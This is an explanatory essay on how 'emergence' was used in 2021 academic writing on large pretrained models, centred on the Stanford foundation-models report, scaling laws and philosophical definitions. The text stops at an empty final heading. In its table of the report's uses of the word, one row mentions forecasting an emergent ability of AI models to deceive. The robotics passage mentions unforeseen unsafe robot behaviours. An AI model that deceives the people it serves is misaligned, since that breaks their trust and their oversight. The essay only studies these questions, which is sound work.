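# Meanings of "emergence" in 2021 academic writing on large pretrained models

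## Large pretrained models in 2021 and the Stanford report

A large pretrained model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of general data before people use it for many specific tasks, such as translation or question answering. By 2021 most research on language processing started from one of a handful of these models, and researchers were building similar ones for images, speech and proteins. In August of that year a group at Stanford University named them *foundation models* in the report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The report sums up their significance as *homogenization*, the tendency of many applications to rely on the same few models, and *emergence*, which it defines as behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

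"Emergence" had several meanings at the time. Writers in 2020 and 2021, including some who wrote parts of the Stanford report, also called an ability emergent because nobody had trained the model for it, because nobody had expected it, or because smaller models lacked it. From 2022 another use spread, for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Developers can train for and expect a behaviour that nobody wrote by hand, as with a spam filter that learns from labelled mail which words point to spam. Academic authors based several arguments for caution on the "emergent" character of large models, so it matters what they meant by it in each case and which claims about risk depended on which meaning.

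### Learning by predicting words

Most of the models in this debate were language models. A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually one word at a time. Given "She unlocked the front", a good one puts a high probability on "door" and a tiny one on "cheese". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of such predictions:

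p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a symbol, and each factor is the probability of that symbol given everything before it. In practice the symbols are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the correct token is "door" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The training procedure then changes the model slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Researchers call this *self-supervised* learning because the text itself supplies the answers. Nobody has to label the text, which let developers train on text at the scale of the web.

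BERT, a Google model from 2018, learns by predicting missing words instead of next words. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I like ___ sprouts". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) designed the model to use the words on both sides of a gap, so "sprouts" makes "Brussels" a good guess. A next-word model that has only "I like" must spread its probability over thousands of possible words.

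A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. A rule that estimates a flat's rent as a × floor area + b has two parameters, a and b, and fitting the rule to known rents means finding good values for them. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and its 2020 successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion. People choose the architecture, the training data and the quantity to minimize, but training sets the value of each parameter, and nobody could say in advance what most of them will end up doing.

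### Pretraining and adaptation

*Pretraining* is this first, general round of training. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 on 40GB of text from 8 million web pages, with the sole aim of predicting the next word, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia.

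A pretrained model continues text, which is rarely what people want from it directly. *Adaptation* fits the model to a task. There are two broad ways to do this.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of a task, which changes its parameters. To classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a developer can add one output layer to BERT and train the model on reviews that people have labelled. Devlin and colleagues used this method to set new records on eleven language-processing tasks, including question answering. Fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, according to Brown and colleagues.

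In *prompting*, the user writes an input that makes the desired output a likely continuation, without changing the model's parameters. For instance, adding "TL;DR" to the end of an article can make a language model summarize it, presumably because summaries often follow those letters on the web. OpenAI had already used prompts to get translations, summaries and answers from GPT-2, though it scored well below specialized systems.

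Prompting works through *in-context learning*, in which a model does a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions. The prompt contains only an instruction in the *zero-shot* condition, an instruction and one solved example in the *one-shot* condition, and as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100, in the *few-shot* condition. A solved example can be as short as the question "What is 48 plus 76?" with the answer 124. The prompt then ends with a new question, and the most likely continuation is an answer in the same format.

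One of their tests measured how often GPT-3 could restore a word after random punctuation marks and spaces had been inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It restored about 8% of the words when the prompt contained only an instruction, 45% when the prompt added one example, and 67% with a hundred examples. Its parameters were the same throughout, so the improvement can only have come from the text of the prompt. In another test, which asked it to restore words spelled backwards, it failed almost every time, with or without examples.

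Whether in-context learning is really learning is open to dispute. Brown and colleagues use the term but explicitly leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern it already met in pretraining. The user sees the same thing in both cases, but the two accounts differ a good deal on how new the ability is, which matters whenever someone calls in-context learning emergent.

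By 2020, putting examples of a task in a model's prompt worked well enough to be taken seriously, but it still clearly trailed the best fine-tuned systems. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests used to compare systems, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt. A large version of BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system of the time reached 89.0. On one of the eight tests, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

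### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts how far a model's average loss will fall as developers add parameters, training data or computation. It does not predict which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss.

The best-known version comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained language models of many sizes and fitted simple curves to the results. For models with enough data and enough training, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as

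L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's would multiply it by about 0.70. That last figure is only rough arithmetic, because the formula assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling, and Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also expected the curve to flatten eventually. It had not done so by GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the loss kept to the trend over another hundredfold increase in computation, with at most a slight departure.

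In 2020, a developer could use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But the law did not predict whether the model would be able to add two numbers or unscramble a word, because it did not relate loss to specific abilities.

### The report and how its authors wrote it

The Stanford report grew out of an informal community of students, faculty and researchers that formed at the university in March 2021. More than 100 people wrote it, and they released it on 18 August 2021 with the launch of the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They define a foundation model as any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Their examples are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. Language models are therefore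 one kind of foundation model, though they were the most prominent kind in 2021.

The Stanford report was meant to give a single account of the technology, its opportunities and its risks. The existing literature covered only parts of the subject, and people from computer science, law, medicine and ethics had found large gaps in their understanding of one another's concerns. The report was also meant to give universities more say, since companies were doing almost all the work of building these models and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an interface that OpenAI controlled. Much of the report surveys existing work, but it also argues that a new class of system had arrived and needed new professional norms.

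Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who directs the centre, explained why the class seemed new in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021). Developers used to build a system for a particular task, such as translation. With the new kind, he says, they first train one very large model on a great deal of data, and only afterwards "go in and discover what it can do". According to Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post by Liang and Rishi Bommasani, the centre settled on the name after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and no use until someone builds on it, and because it can be shaky.

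The body of the report has 26 sections in four parts, on capabilities, applications, technology and society. Subjects range from robotics to law to the environmental impact of training. A different subset of authors wrote each section, and they are named at its start. Alex Tamkin alone wrote the section on training, and five people wrote the one on adaptation. Liang conceived the overall framing and led the writing with Bommasani. They caution that not every author holds every view in the text.

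Different people wrote the report's sections, so "emergence" can easily carry several meanings in it. The introduction defines the word, but the people who wrote about security or education had no pressing reason to go back to that definition. "Foundation model" was a new term, so anyone using it had to learn what it meant. "Emergent" was already in use, both as ordinary English for something just appearing and as a loose technical word, so a writer could use it without checking. Two people coordinated the whole report and many discussions crossed section boundaries, which encouraged consistent usage. Still, a reader has to check each use rather than assume that the word means the same thing in every section. Two writers may use "emergent" differently and hold all the same views about the models.

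The version of the report now on arXiv is a revision from July 2022, so a sentence in it may not have been in the August 2021 text. The web summary that Bommasani and colleagues posted on the centre's site has a slightly different abstract and lists two more authors. The clause about scale producing "new emergent capabilities" is the same in both.

The report drew a large response, and in October 2021 Stanford CRFM published a set of replies, *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"*. The writers were Jacob Steinhardt, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis, Jitendra Malik, Su Lin Blodgett, Michael Madaio and Girish Sastry, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. Bommasani and Liang answered the wider reaction in their post of 18 October. They defended the name, denied that the models were the foundation of AI as a whole, and wrote that the current course of development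 was not inevitable.

A blog post by two writers uses the idea of emergence twice without discussing what "emergent" means. In one place it says that foundation models show "surprising emergent capabilities", which concerns what people had expected. In another it calls the models "bottom-up" because structure "emerges from the data", which concerns where the structure comes from and would be true even if everyone had expected it. Having a hundred authors makes inconsistent vocabulary more likely, but it also occurs in this post by two.

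## The report's definition: behaviour induced by training instead of designed

Bommasani and colleagues introduce emergence as meaning that "the behavior of a system is implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". A programmer constructs a behaviour explicitly by writing down the steps that produce it. To convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, she can write "subtract 32, then multiply by 5/9". She can induce the same behaviour by giving a learning algorithm a few hundred pairs of thermometer readings and having it fit a line, C = a × F + b. The algorithm will arrive at roughly a = 0.556 and b = −17.8, which is the same rule. The rule was only implicit in the readings, and the programmer need not have known it.

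The two programs give the same answers, but only the fitted one's behaviour is emergent by this definition. The definition depends on how a behaviour arose, so testing the outputs cannot show whether it applies.

The definition leaves out several things that people now associate with the word. It does not require that a model reach a certain size, that a behaviour appear suddenly or be surprising, or that the model be compared with smaller ones. After a semicolon, the same sentence calls emergence a source of scientific excitement and of anxiety about unanticipated consequences. Such consequences are something that emergence may lead to, though a hurried reader can easily take them as part of its meaning.

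"Induce" is also slightly ambiguous. In ordinary English it can mean simply "bring about", as when a doctor induces labour, and in that sense every design induces its side effects. Bommasani and colleagues evidently use it in a narrower sense. In the history that follows the definition, they describe a learning algorithm inducing a solution from data, and in the caption to their diagram of that history they explain "emerges" as "is inferred automatically".

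### What developers stopped writing

The history covers about thirty years, during which developers wrote less and less of the system themselves. Before machine learning took hold in the 1990s, they mostly specified how to solve a task. Afterwards they supplied examples and left the method to a learning algorithm. But for data as complicated as a sentence or a photograph, experts still had to write code that turned the raw data into more informative quantities, called *features*. One example is SIFT, a 1999 computer vision procedure that describes distinctive spots in an image in a way that still works when the image is resized or rotated.

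Deep learning, which revived around 2010, made much of that preparation unnecessary. Developers trained many-layered networks directly on pixels, and the features formed during training. In 2012, a network called AlexNet made large gains this way on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from the end of 2018. These models may even perform functions that no developer specified in advance, such as in-context learning. They credit the change to scale and to *transfer learning*, carrying over what a model learned on one task to another. Scale required better hardware (the speed and memory of graphics processors had grown tenfold in four years), the Transformer architecture, and far more data. These factors explain when the change happened but are not part of the definition.

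Homogenization grows alongside emergence in this history. Machine learning let many applications use one algorithm, deep learning let them use one kind of network, and foundation models let them use the same model. Emergence and homogenization go together because once people stop writing the task-specific parts, whatever they still write is much the same for every task.

What emerges also changes in the report's history of the field, from a method in a spam filter to an internal component in an image network to an ability in GPT-3. Strictly, an internal component is not "the behavior of a system", so the report uses the word a little more broadly in this history than in its definition.

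### Five cases

**A spam filter.** Logistic regression gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and converts the total z into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

p(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, each w is that word's weight, and b is a starting value. Suppose that training on labelled mail gives b = −2, with weights of 1.5 for "free", 2.5 for "prize" and −3 for "meeting". A message with "free" and "prize" has z = −2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 2, so the filter gives it a probability of about 0.88 of being spam. If the message also contains "meeting", z falls to −1 and the probability to about 0.27. The developer chose the formula and the list of words, and she wanted the filter to sort spam. But training set the weights, so the filter's method is emergent. It is also transparent, since she can print the weights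 and read them.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes how, in a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the first layer can pick out simple boundaries, the next layer larger structures, and later layers the whole object. Training penalises the network only for wrong labels, not for failing to detect edges. Edge detectors form because they help the network label images correctly. A researcher who has seen a few such networks will expect edge detectors in the next one, but they will still be emergent because training produced them and she did not design them.

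BERT's ability to fill in a missing word is emergent under the report's definition, even though its training directly rewards this behaviour. The developers at Google wrote the training objective, but they did not write a rule that "Brussels" goes with "sprouts". "Induced" therefore does not mean "not trained for".

With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could often remove stray punctuation from a word. A programmer could construct this behaviour with one line of code that deletes every character that is not a letter, but nobody at OpenAI wrote that line for GPT-3. The user's examples contained the results but not a procedure for getting them. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers had neither trained for in-context learning nor anticipated it, but the ability would fit their definition without those claims.

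In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses Douglas Hofstadter's example of an operating system that overloads when about 35 people use it at once. People wrote every rule in the system, but the number 35 appears in none of them and results from how the rules interact. The overload may thoroughly surprise whoever runs the machine, but it is not induced in the narrow sense because no learning algorithm was involved.

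Nobody explicitly constructed the limit of 35, but it was not induced by training either, so "induced" and "constructed" do not cover every case. Taking "induced" in a wider sense would make the overload emergent, but it would make most software bugs emergent too. It would also contradict the history, in which machine learning brought a rise in emergence, because programs before the 1990s already had plenty of unexpected interactions. The narrow reading is better, and on that reading surprise is not evidence that a behaviour is emergent.

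### A matter of degree

If a spam filter is emergent, then so is practically everything in machine learning, and the word seems useless for distinguishing large models. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, raises a similar objection to the usual approach of defining emergence by properties that a whole has and its parts lack, because so many ordinary properties then qualify. Jacob Steinhardt also criticized the Stanford definition in October 2021.

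Bommasani and colleagues could reply that emergence comes in degrees, and their diagram shows "increasing emergence". Listing what people still have to specify makes this fairly concrete. For the spam filter, they specify the task, the labelled examples and the features, and for the image network, only the task and the labelled examples. For GPT-3, they specify a mass of text and the objective of predicting the next token, and the user supplies the task later. The list gets shorter each time, so the reply does separate foundation models from older systems.

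The report's definition does little to separate large models from small ones. Brown and colleagues specified much the same things for all eight versions of GPT-3, apart from size. All eight are therefore equally emergent if the measure is how much the designers specified. Counting induced abilities instead would put the largest version ahead, but that requires a list of tasks and a pass mark for each, which the definition doesn't supply. The Stanford writers add something to their definition when they connect emergence with scale.

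The report's definition of emergence also covers spam filters whose behaviour nobody wrote. How serious a fault this is depends on how the word is used. An argument for being careful with such systems can still hold, because a property can make things dangerous without being unique to them, as flammability does for petrol. A claim that foundation models are something new has to rely on the difference in degree between them and earlier systems.

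### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers had used the word "emergence" for generations by 2021, mostly for a relation between a whole and its parts. C. D. Broad gave one classic formulation in 1925, quoted in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Emergent Properties*. He held that the characteristic properties of certain wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Chalmers uses *strong emergence* for cases like this, in which truths about the higher level cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

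Strong emergence has no bearing on the behaviour that Bommasani and colleagues describe. GPT-3 calculates the probabilities of the next token from its parameters and the prompt, using arithmetic that a person could do by hand with enough time.

*Weak emergence* is closer, but the term has two definitions. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Bedau's stricter definition, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), requires that the phenomenon can be derived from the starting conditions and the rules for the small parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five cells,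 the R pentomino, grows in all directions and throws off smaller patterns. The only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life and nothing in it learns from data, so Bedau's favourite example of emergence falls outside the Stanford definition. The spam filter meets the Stanford definition because its weights came from data, but it doesn't meet Bedau's, because anyone can see from the weights which words raise the score without running the filter on a message.

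Bedau also insists that his test does not depend on what people know, since even a being with unlimited computing power would have to simulate the system. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which defends a reading of his view, Wilson and others have objected that the test can only be about knowledge.

An older text, Chalmers's *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), comes nearer to the Stanford definition. In these posts to an internet discussion group, Chalmers contrasts ordinary COBOL programs with connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks. With COBOL, he writes, "you only get out what you put in". A connectionist designs only the low level and hopes that interesting behaviour will appear above it. This is nearly the Stanford report's distinction between "constructed" and "induced" behaviour.

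On the more general of the two definitions Chalmers favours, however, a property is emergent when it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. In a follow-up post he concedes that whether a property is emergent then depends on which goal one has in mind. Intelligence is emergent if one treats evolution as aiming at the replication of genes or at organisms that survive, but not if one treats it as aiming at intelligent organisms. Similarly, BERT's usefulness for classifying film reviews is emergent if its developers' goal was to predict hidden words, but not if, as seems more likely, that was only a means to a model useful for many tasks. Under the Stanford definition, the answer is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether somebody wrote the behaviour. This is an advantage, since it is usually easier to find out what people wrote than what their goals were.

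### The complex-systems test

Scientists who study systems of many interacting parts have their own standards for the word "emergence", and some of them think that AI researchers misuse it. In Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the central requirement is a new, more compact description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Fluids are the standard example. One could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass.

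Krakauer and colleagues explicitly do not require the description to appear abruptly. They list rapid change as one of five conditions, of which at least some should hold. The others are new organization as a system grows, compressed internal representations that the system actually uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on another. The physicist Ross McKenzie also leaves discontinuity out of his definition in McKenzie (2025), *Emergence*, which requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack. He points out that density jumps when a liquid boils, but that a suitable path through temperature and pressure turns the liquid into gas with no jump. Both papers trace their idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More is Different". The Stanford definition is therefore not unusual in leaving out suddenness.

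However, the two approaches disagree about training. Bommasani and colleagues call a behaviour emergent because it is learned from data, whereas Krakauer and colleagues treat such learning as a reason against using the word. They observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to produce a particular result. Quartz, by contrast, generates a voltage under pressure although nothing designed or trained it to do so. Its complex behaviour comes from simple parts that interact simply, which they call "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models draw theirs from a complicated environment, which they call "knowledge-in". Because a language model absorbs a great deal of structure from text, good performance alone is weak evidence of emergence. Researchers must also look inside the model and find the compact description.

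One candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network, which would qualify as emergent regardless of the network's size. Krakauer and colleagues are still hesitant to call it emergent, because another study described the internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because the evidence that the network uses the representation to predict moves is weak.

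None of these writers goes through the five cases above, but their definitions plausibly sort them as follows.

| Case | Bommasani and colleagues: learned from data | Bedau: derivable only by simulation | Chalmers: outside the designer's goals | Krakauer and colleagues: compact new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edge detectors | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Possibly |
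| BERT filling a gap | Yes | Probably | Depends on the goal | Unknown |
| GPT-3 following a prompt | Yes | Probably | Depends on the goal | Unknown |
| Overload at 35 users | No | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

The word's connotations also differ. Emergence in the complex-systems sense is good news for anyone who has to manage a system, because a compact description gives them a way to predict and control it. In the Stanford report the word is partly a warning, and a physicist who read it there without the definition could well misunderstand it. The objection to the vocabulary is therefore fair, but it does not affect the claim that nobody wrote these behaviours into the models, which would be equally true under another name.

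### A philosopher's defence of the word

Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks "emergence" is the right word for neural networks. He starts from a contrast much like the Stanford report's. In the symbolic approach to AI, people write rules and can trace how the program applies them one at a time. In the neural approach, training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the data. A network that has learned to recognise cats will recognise them in new pictures, and the ability is spread across its weights, with no identifiable rule for cats.

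Havlík dislikes definitions that depend on a jump in performance as models grow. If people had only ever built models large enough to acquire all their abilities easily, he says, nobody could call an ability emergent on the ground that small models lack it, but the abilities would still have arisen and would still have causes. He also discusses rival definitions that Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni collected from the literature, including "a property that the model learned from the pre-training data", which is close to the Stanford meaning. He regards them all as partial features of a single phenomenon.

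One of his two positive arguments is that the network has abilities that no single neuron has. This is true, but Huneman finds this sort of definition trivial. No single line of a hand-written chess program plays chess either, so the argument cannot show why the word "emergence" should apply to the network and not to the program.

The other strand comes from Bedau. Havlík argues that nobody can work out from a network's neurons or data which abilities it will have, and that the only way to find out is to make the abilities occur. As evidence of how sensitive training is, he cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing a single initial weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as starting again from new random values. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because the resulting networks might all recognise cats about equally well.

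The argument from Bedau is still the better of the two because it could turn out to be wrong. It would weaken each time researchers correctly predicted an ability before training a model. Scaling laws already let them predict one large-scale property, the loss, but in 2021 nobody could do the same for arithmetic or translation.

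## Other meanings of "emergent" in the same report

Bommasani and colleagues define emergence near the start of their section 1.1. Before that section ends, they also write that GPT-3's in-context learning came from scale, that nobody trained for it and that nobody expected it. Writers elsewhere in the report lean on one or another of these ideas, usually without going back to the definition. Together with the use that spread from 2022, this gives five meanings:

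- *Induced*: training produced the behaviour and no designer wrote it. This is the stated definition.
- *Not trained for*: no training objective or labelled data aimed at the behaviour.
- *Unanticipated*: the developers did not expect the behaviour before they observed it.
- *Scale-dependent*: smaller models lack the behaviour or barely show it, and larger ones have it, whether it arrives gradually or not.
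- *Abrupt*: performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises sharply.

The report often uses the word in its ordinary sense. The vision section mentions "the emergence of ImageNet", meaning its arrival. In the section on the philosophy of understanding, Christopher Potts and five co-authors suggest that understanding language "may emerge as a prerequisite" for holding artificial agents accountable, meaning that it may turn out to be one. The robotics section has a borderline case. Engineers have to set a robot's safety limits before it starts collecting data in, say, an unfamiliar kitchen, and "unforeseen unsafe behaviors" may emerge afterwards. Here "emerge" only means that the behaviours appear, since the surprise comes from "unforeseen".

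The table sorts the main technical uses of "emergent" in the abstract, the introduction and the sections on reasoning, modeling, training and evaluation. The introduction has no separate byline.

| Passage | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "their scale results in new emergent capabilities" | Scale-dependent, or induced if only "new" refers to scale |
| Abstract | Nobody clearly understands what the models can do "due to their emergent properties" | Induced, possibly unanticipated |
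| 1.1, definition | "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed" | Induced |
| 1.1, history | Features "would emerge through training" | Induced |
| 1.1, on GPT-3 | "surprising emergence which results from scale" | Unanticipated and scale-dependent |
| 1.1, on GPT-3 | "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise" | Not trained for and unanticipated |
| 1.1, on risk | "emergent qualities rather than their explicit construction" | Induced |
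| 1.3, on access to models | "due to the emergent nature of these foundation models" | Scale-dependent |
| 1.3, summary | "a technology relying largely on emergent behavior" | Induced |
| 1.4.3, on the AI safety section | "forecasting the emergent behaviors", such as an ability to deceive | Not yet present: unanticipated or scale-dependent |
| 1.4.3, on the interpretability section | "unexpected emergent properties" | Induced, with surprise added |
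| 2, opening (no byline) | Capabilities that "surprisingly emerge from their learning process" | Induced, with surprise added |
| 2.4.3, reasoning (Yuhuai Wu and seven others) | Letting a hierarchy of steps "emerge by itself during learning" | Induced |
| 4.1.4, modeling (Drew Hudson and six others) | In-context learning may "emerge as a by-product" | Not trained for |
| 4.1.5, modeling (the same) | Specialized parts of a network "naturally emerge through learning" | Induced |
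| 4.2.1, training (Alex Tamkin) | "the emergence of powerful capabilities given a fixed compute budget" | Induced |
| 4.2.3, training (Tamkin) | "emergent properties that result almost as an afterthought of training" | Not trained for |
| 4.4.1, evaluation (Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab) | "emergent skills" that will be "difficult to anticipate" | Unanticipated |
| 4.4.2, evaluation (the same) | "emergent properties", with in-context learning as the case study | Unanticipated |

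None of these passages needs the abrupt meaning.

Some writers discuss closely related ideas without using the word "emergent". The introduction's summary of the theory section notes that a model's training and its later use may involve completely different tasks, which is the idea of abilities the model was not trained for. The summary of the security section warns of "function creep", the use of a model for purposes nobody intended. Function creep concerns how people use a model, so it could happen even if the developers had planned all of the model's abilities.

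### Where the definition fits

Most of these uses still make sense if "emergent" is replaced with "produced by training and not written by anyone". The abstract then reads that scale results in new capabilities that nobody wrote, and "new" alone expresses the comparison with smaller models. "Unexpected emergent properties" also still makes sense, because "unexpected" would be redundant if "emergent" already meant it.

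The sentence about GPT-3 in section 1.1 is harder to judge. There the report describes in-context learning as "an emergent property" and says that nobody had trained for or anticipated it. Given the definition a few pages earlier, the natural reading is that these are further facts about a property that is already emergent. But this is the report's first developed example of an emergent ability in a foundation model, and people tend to learn words from examples. A reader who has forgotten the definition could easily think these facts explain what "emergent" means.

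In the evaluation section, "emergent" cannot simply mean "induced". GPT-3's skill at predicting the next word is induced, but developers can easily measure it by looking at the probabilities the model gives to words in text it has not seen. Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab pick out in-context learning because the usual tests, which score a system on a task chosen beforehand, offer no clear way to discover it. They credit Brown and colleagues with identifying it by exploring GPT-3 directly. Since the problem they describe is not knowing what to test for, "emergent" has to mean "unanticipated" here.

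Tamkin's "afterthought of training" fits the report's definition, but his next sentence shows that he means something narrower. He asks whether developers could make the ability to understand and carry out goals part of the training objective. One method he mentions is to train a model on sequences of actions so that it can be asked directly for a given result. If this worked, the ability would no longer be an afterthought, but it would be just as emergent by the report's definition, because it would still be induced, with nobody writing the steps.

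The report's large number of authors explains less of this variety than one might expect, since most of it is in the introduction, where the definition and three other meanings appear within a few pages. Bommasani helped lead the writing of that introduction and is also the first-named author of the evaluation section, which uses "emergent" for what nobody anticipated. Personal habit may explain the two passages that treat prompting as a side effect of training, since Tamkin wrote one alone and co-wrote the other with six people.

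### Scale and "the right questions"

The report departs furthest from the definition when it discusses who can do research on these models. Bommasani and colleagues are concerned that universities cannot afford to train anything like GPT-3 and have only limited access to it. They think academics could work with smaller models where scale changes only a quantity, such as accuracy, because scaling laws make the change regular enough to extrapolate. But "due to the emergent nature" of foundation models, some functions, such as in-context learning, have been demonstrated only in models of sufficient size, "so scale is needed to even ask the right questions".

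Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the order of the examples in a prompt affects the answers. If the examples have no effect on her model's answers, she will find no effect of order and learn nothing about GPT-3. If she were studying accuracy instead, she could measure several small models and plot a curve.

The argument that research requires scale works only if "emergent" means "absent from smaller models". A spam filter is emergent by the report's definition, and anyone can study one on a laptop. But under the scale-dependent meaning, "due to the emergent nature" only repeats that smaller models lack the ability. The observation about in-context learning supports the argument by itself, and the sentence would be clearer without the word "emergent".

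How much scale researchers need also depends on what they want to do. Studying in-context learning requires using a large model, which is much cheaper than training one. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers already do productive work on released models such as BERT. But they argue that while researchers can find a defect, such as a bias, in a finished model, they may need more than access to that model to design a better architecture or training objective that removes it. This is a reasonable case for letting academics train large models, though it is about fixing models rather than asking questions about them.

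The report proposes that governments pay for shared computing, as they paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and mentions a proposed National Research Cloud in the United States. It also discusses having volunteers lend their computers, as in the Folding@home project on proteins, though slow connections make it hard to train large models this way. Both approaches are easier to justify if small models cannot show the behaviour of interest. The evidence for that is that nobody had demonstrated in-context learning in a small model by 2021, so a single good demonstration would weaken the case.

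### In-context learning under each meaning

Most of the passages that name a particular ability use in-context learning as the example. The report's evidence about in-context learning supports some of the five meanings much better than others.

In-context learning in GPT-3 is certainly induced, because nobody at OpenAI wrote a procedure for unscrambling words or translating from examples in a prompt. Nobody explicitly trained for it either, since GPT-3's training objective did not include solving tasks from examples. GPT-3 has no outside store of facts to look things up in, so it has to represent its input within a limited memory. In the modeling section, Hudson and her co-authors suggest that this pressure may have produced in-context learning as a by-product, but they do not report a test of the idea.

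Although GPT-3's training objective did not aim at in-context learning, it strongly influenced what kind of prompting would be possible. Tamkin points out in a footnote that the objective made it possible to steer the model with a prefix, which is text placed before the part that the model writes. At every step of training, GPT-3 had to use the text so far to predict what came next, and a prompt is also text so far. Models such as BERT are instead suited to replacing text in the middle of a passage or fixing a typo. "Not trained for" is therefore accurate as a description of what the developers aimed at, but misleading if it suggests that the ability had nothing to do with the training.

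The evidence that in-context learning was unanticipated is thinner. Bommasani and colleagues state that it was, but they do not say what OpenAI's researchers expected before they trained GPT-3. The adaptation section, by Xiang Lisa Li and four co-authors, gives some reason for doubt. It credits the 2019 paper on GPT-2 with the "TL;DR" prompt for summaries, which appears to fit the introduction's description of in-context learning as adapting a model to a task "simply by providing it with a *prompt*". OpenAI had therefore seen a weak form of the ability a year before GPT-3. It might not have anticipated how well the larger model would do, or how much solved examples in the prompt would help, but that is a smaller surprise than the introduction suggests.

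Scale-dependence runs into the same difficulty, because GPT-2 is the smaller model in the comparison. The introduction compares the two models' parameter counts and states that GPT-3 "permits" in-context learning. If GPT-2 could already follow a prompt, though badly, then whether the ability counts as scale-dependent depends on how well a model must perform to have it. It is fair to say that *strong* in-context learning had appeared only in the larger model.

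Comparing two models is also weak evidence of what caused the difference between them. GPT-3 had more parameters than GPT-2 but also far more training data (570 gigabytes against 40, according to figures the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger takes from *The Economist*). Tamkin's section adds that the training method matters even when the amount of computation is fixed. One way of training the image-and-text model CLIP was about twelve times as efficient as another. An ability may therefore need less scale with a better method, so "models of sufficient size" does not refer to a fixed size.

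The introduction's evidence cannot show whether in-context learning appeared abruptly, because it covers only two model sizes. Researchers would need results from several sizes in between. The statement that some functions "have only been demonstrated in models of sufficient size" is consistent with a threshold, but it would also be true if the ability had improved slowly until someone thought it worth demonstrating. None of these passages claims a jump, and one contributor, Tamkin, writes of "the surprising predictability of how capabilities scale".

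In-context learning is therefore a good example of an induced ability that no objective was designed to produce. Calling it unanticipated or scale-dependent requires qualifications that the introduction does not give. Someone can agree that it is emergent in the induced sense without agreeing that it surprised its developers or that smaller models lack it.

### How readers and the lead authors used the word

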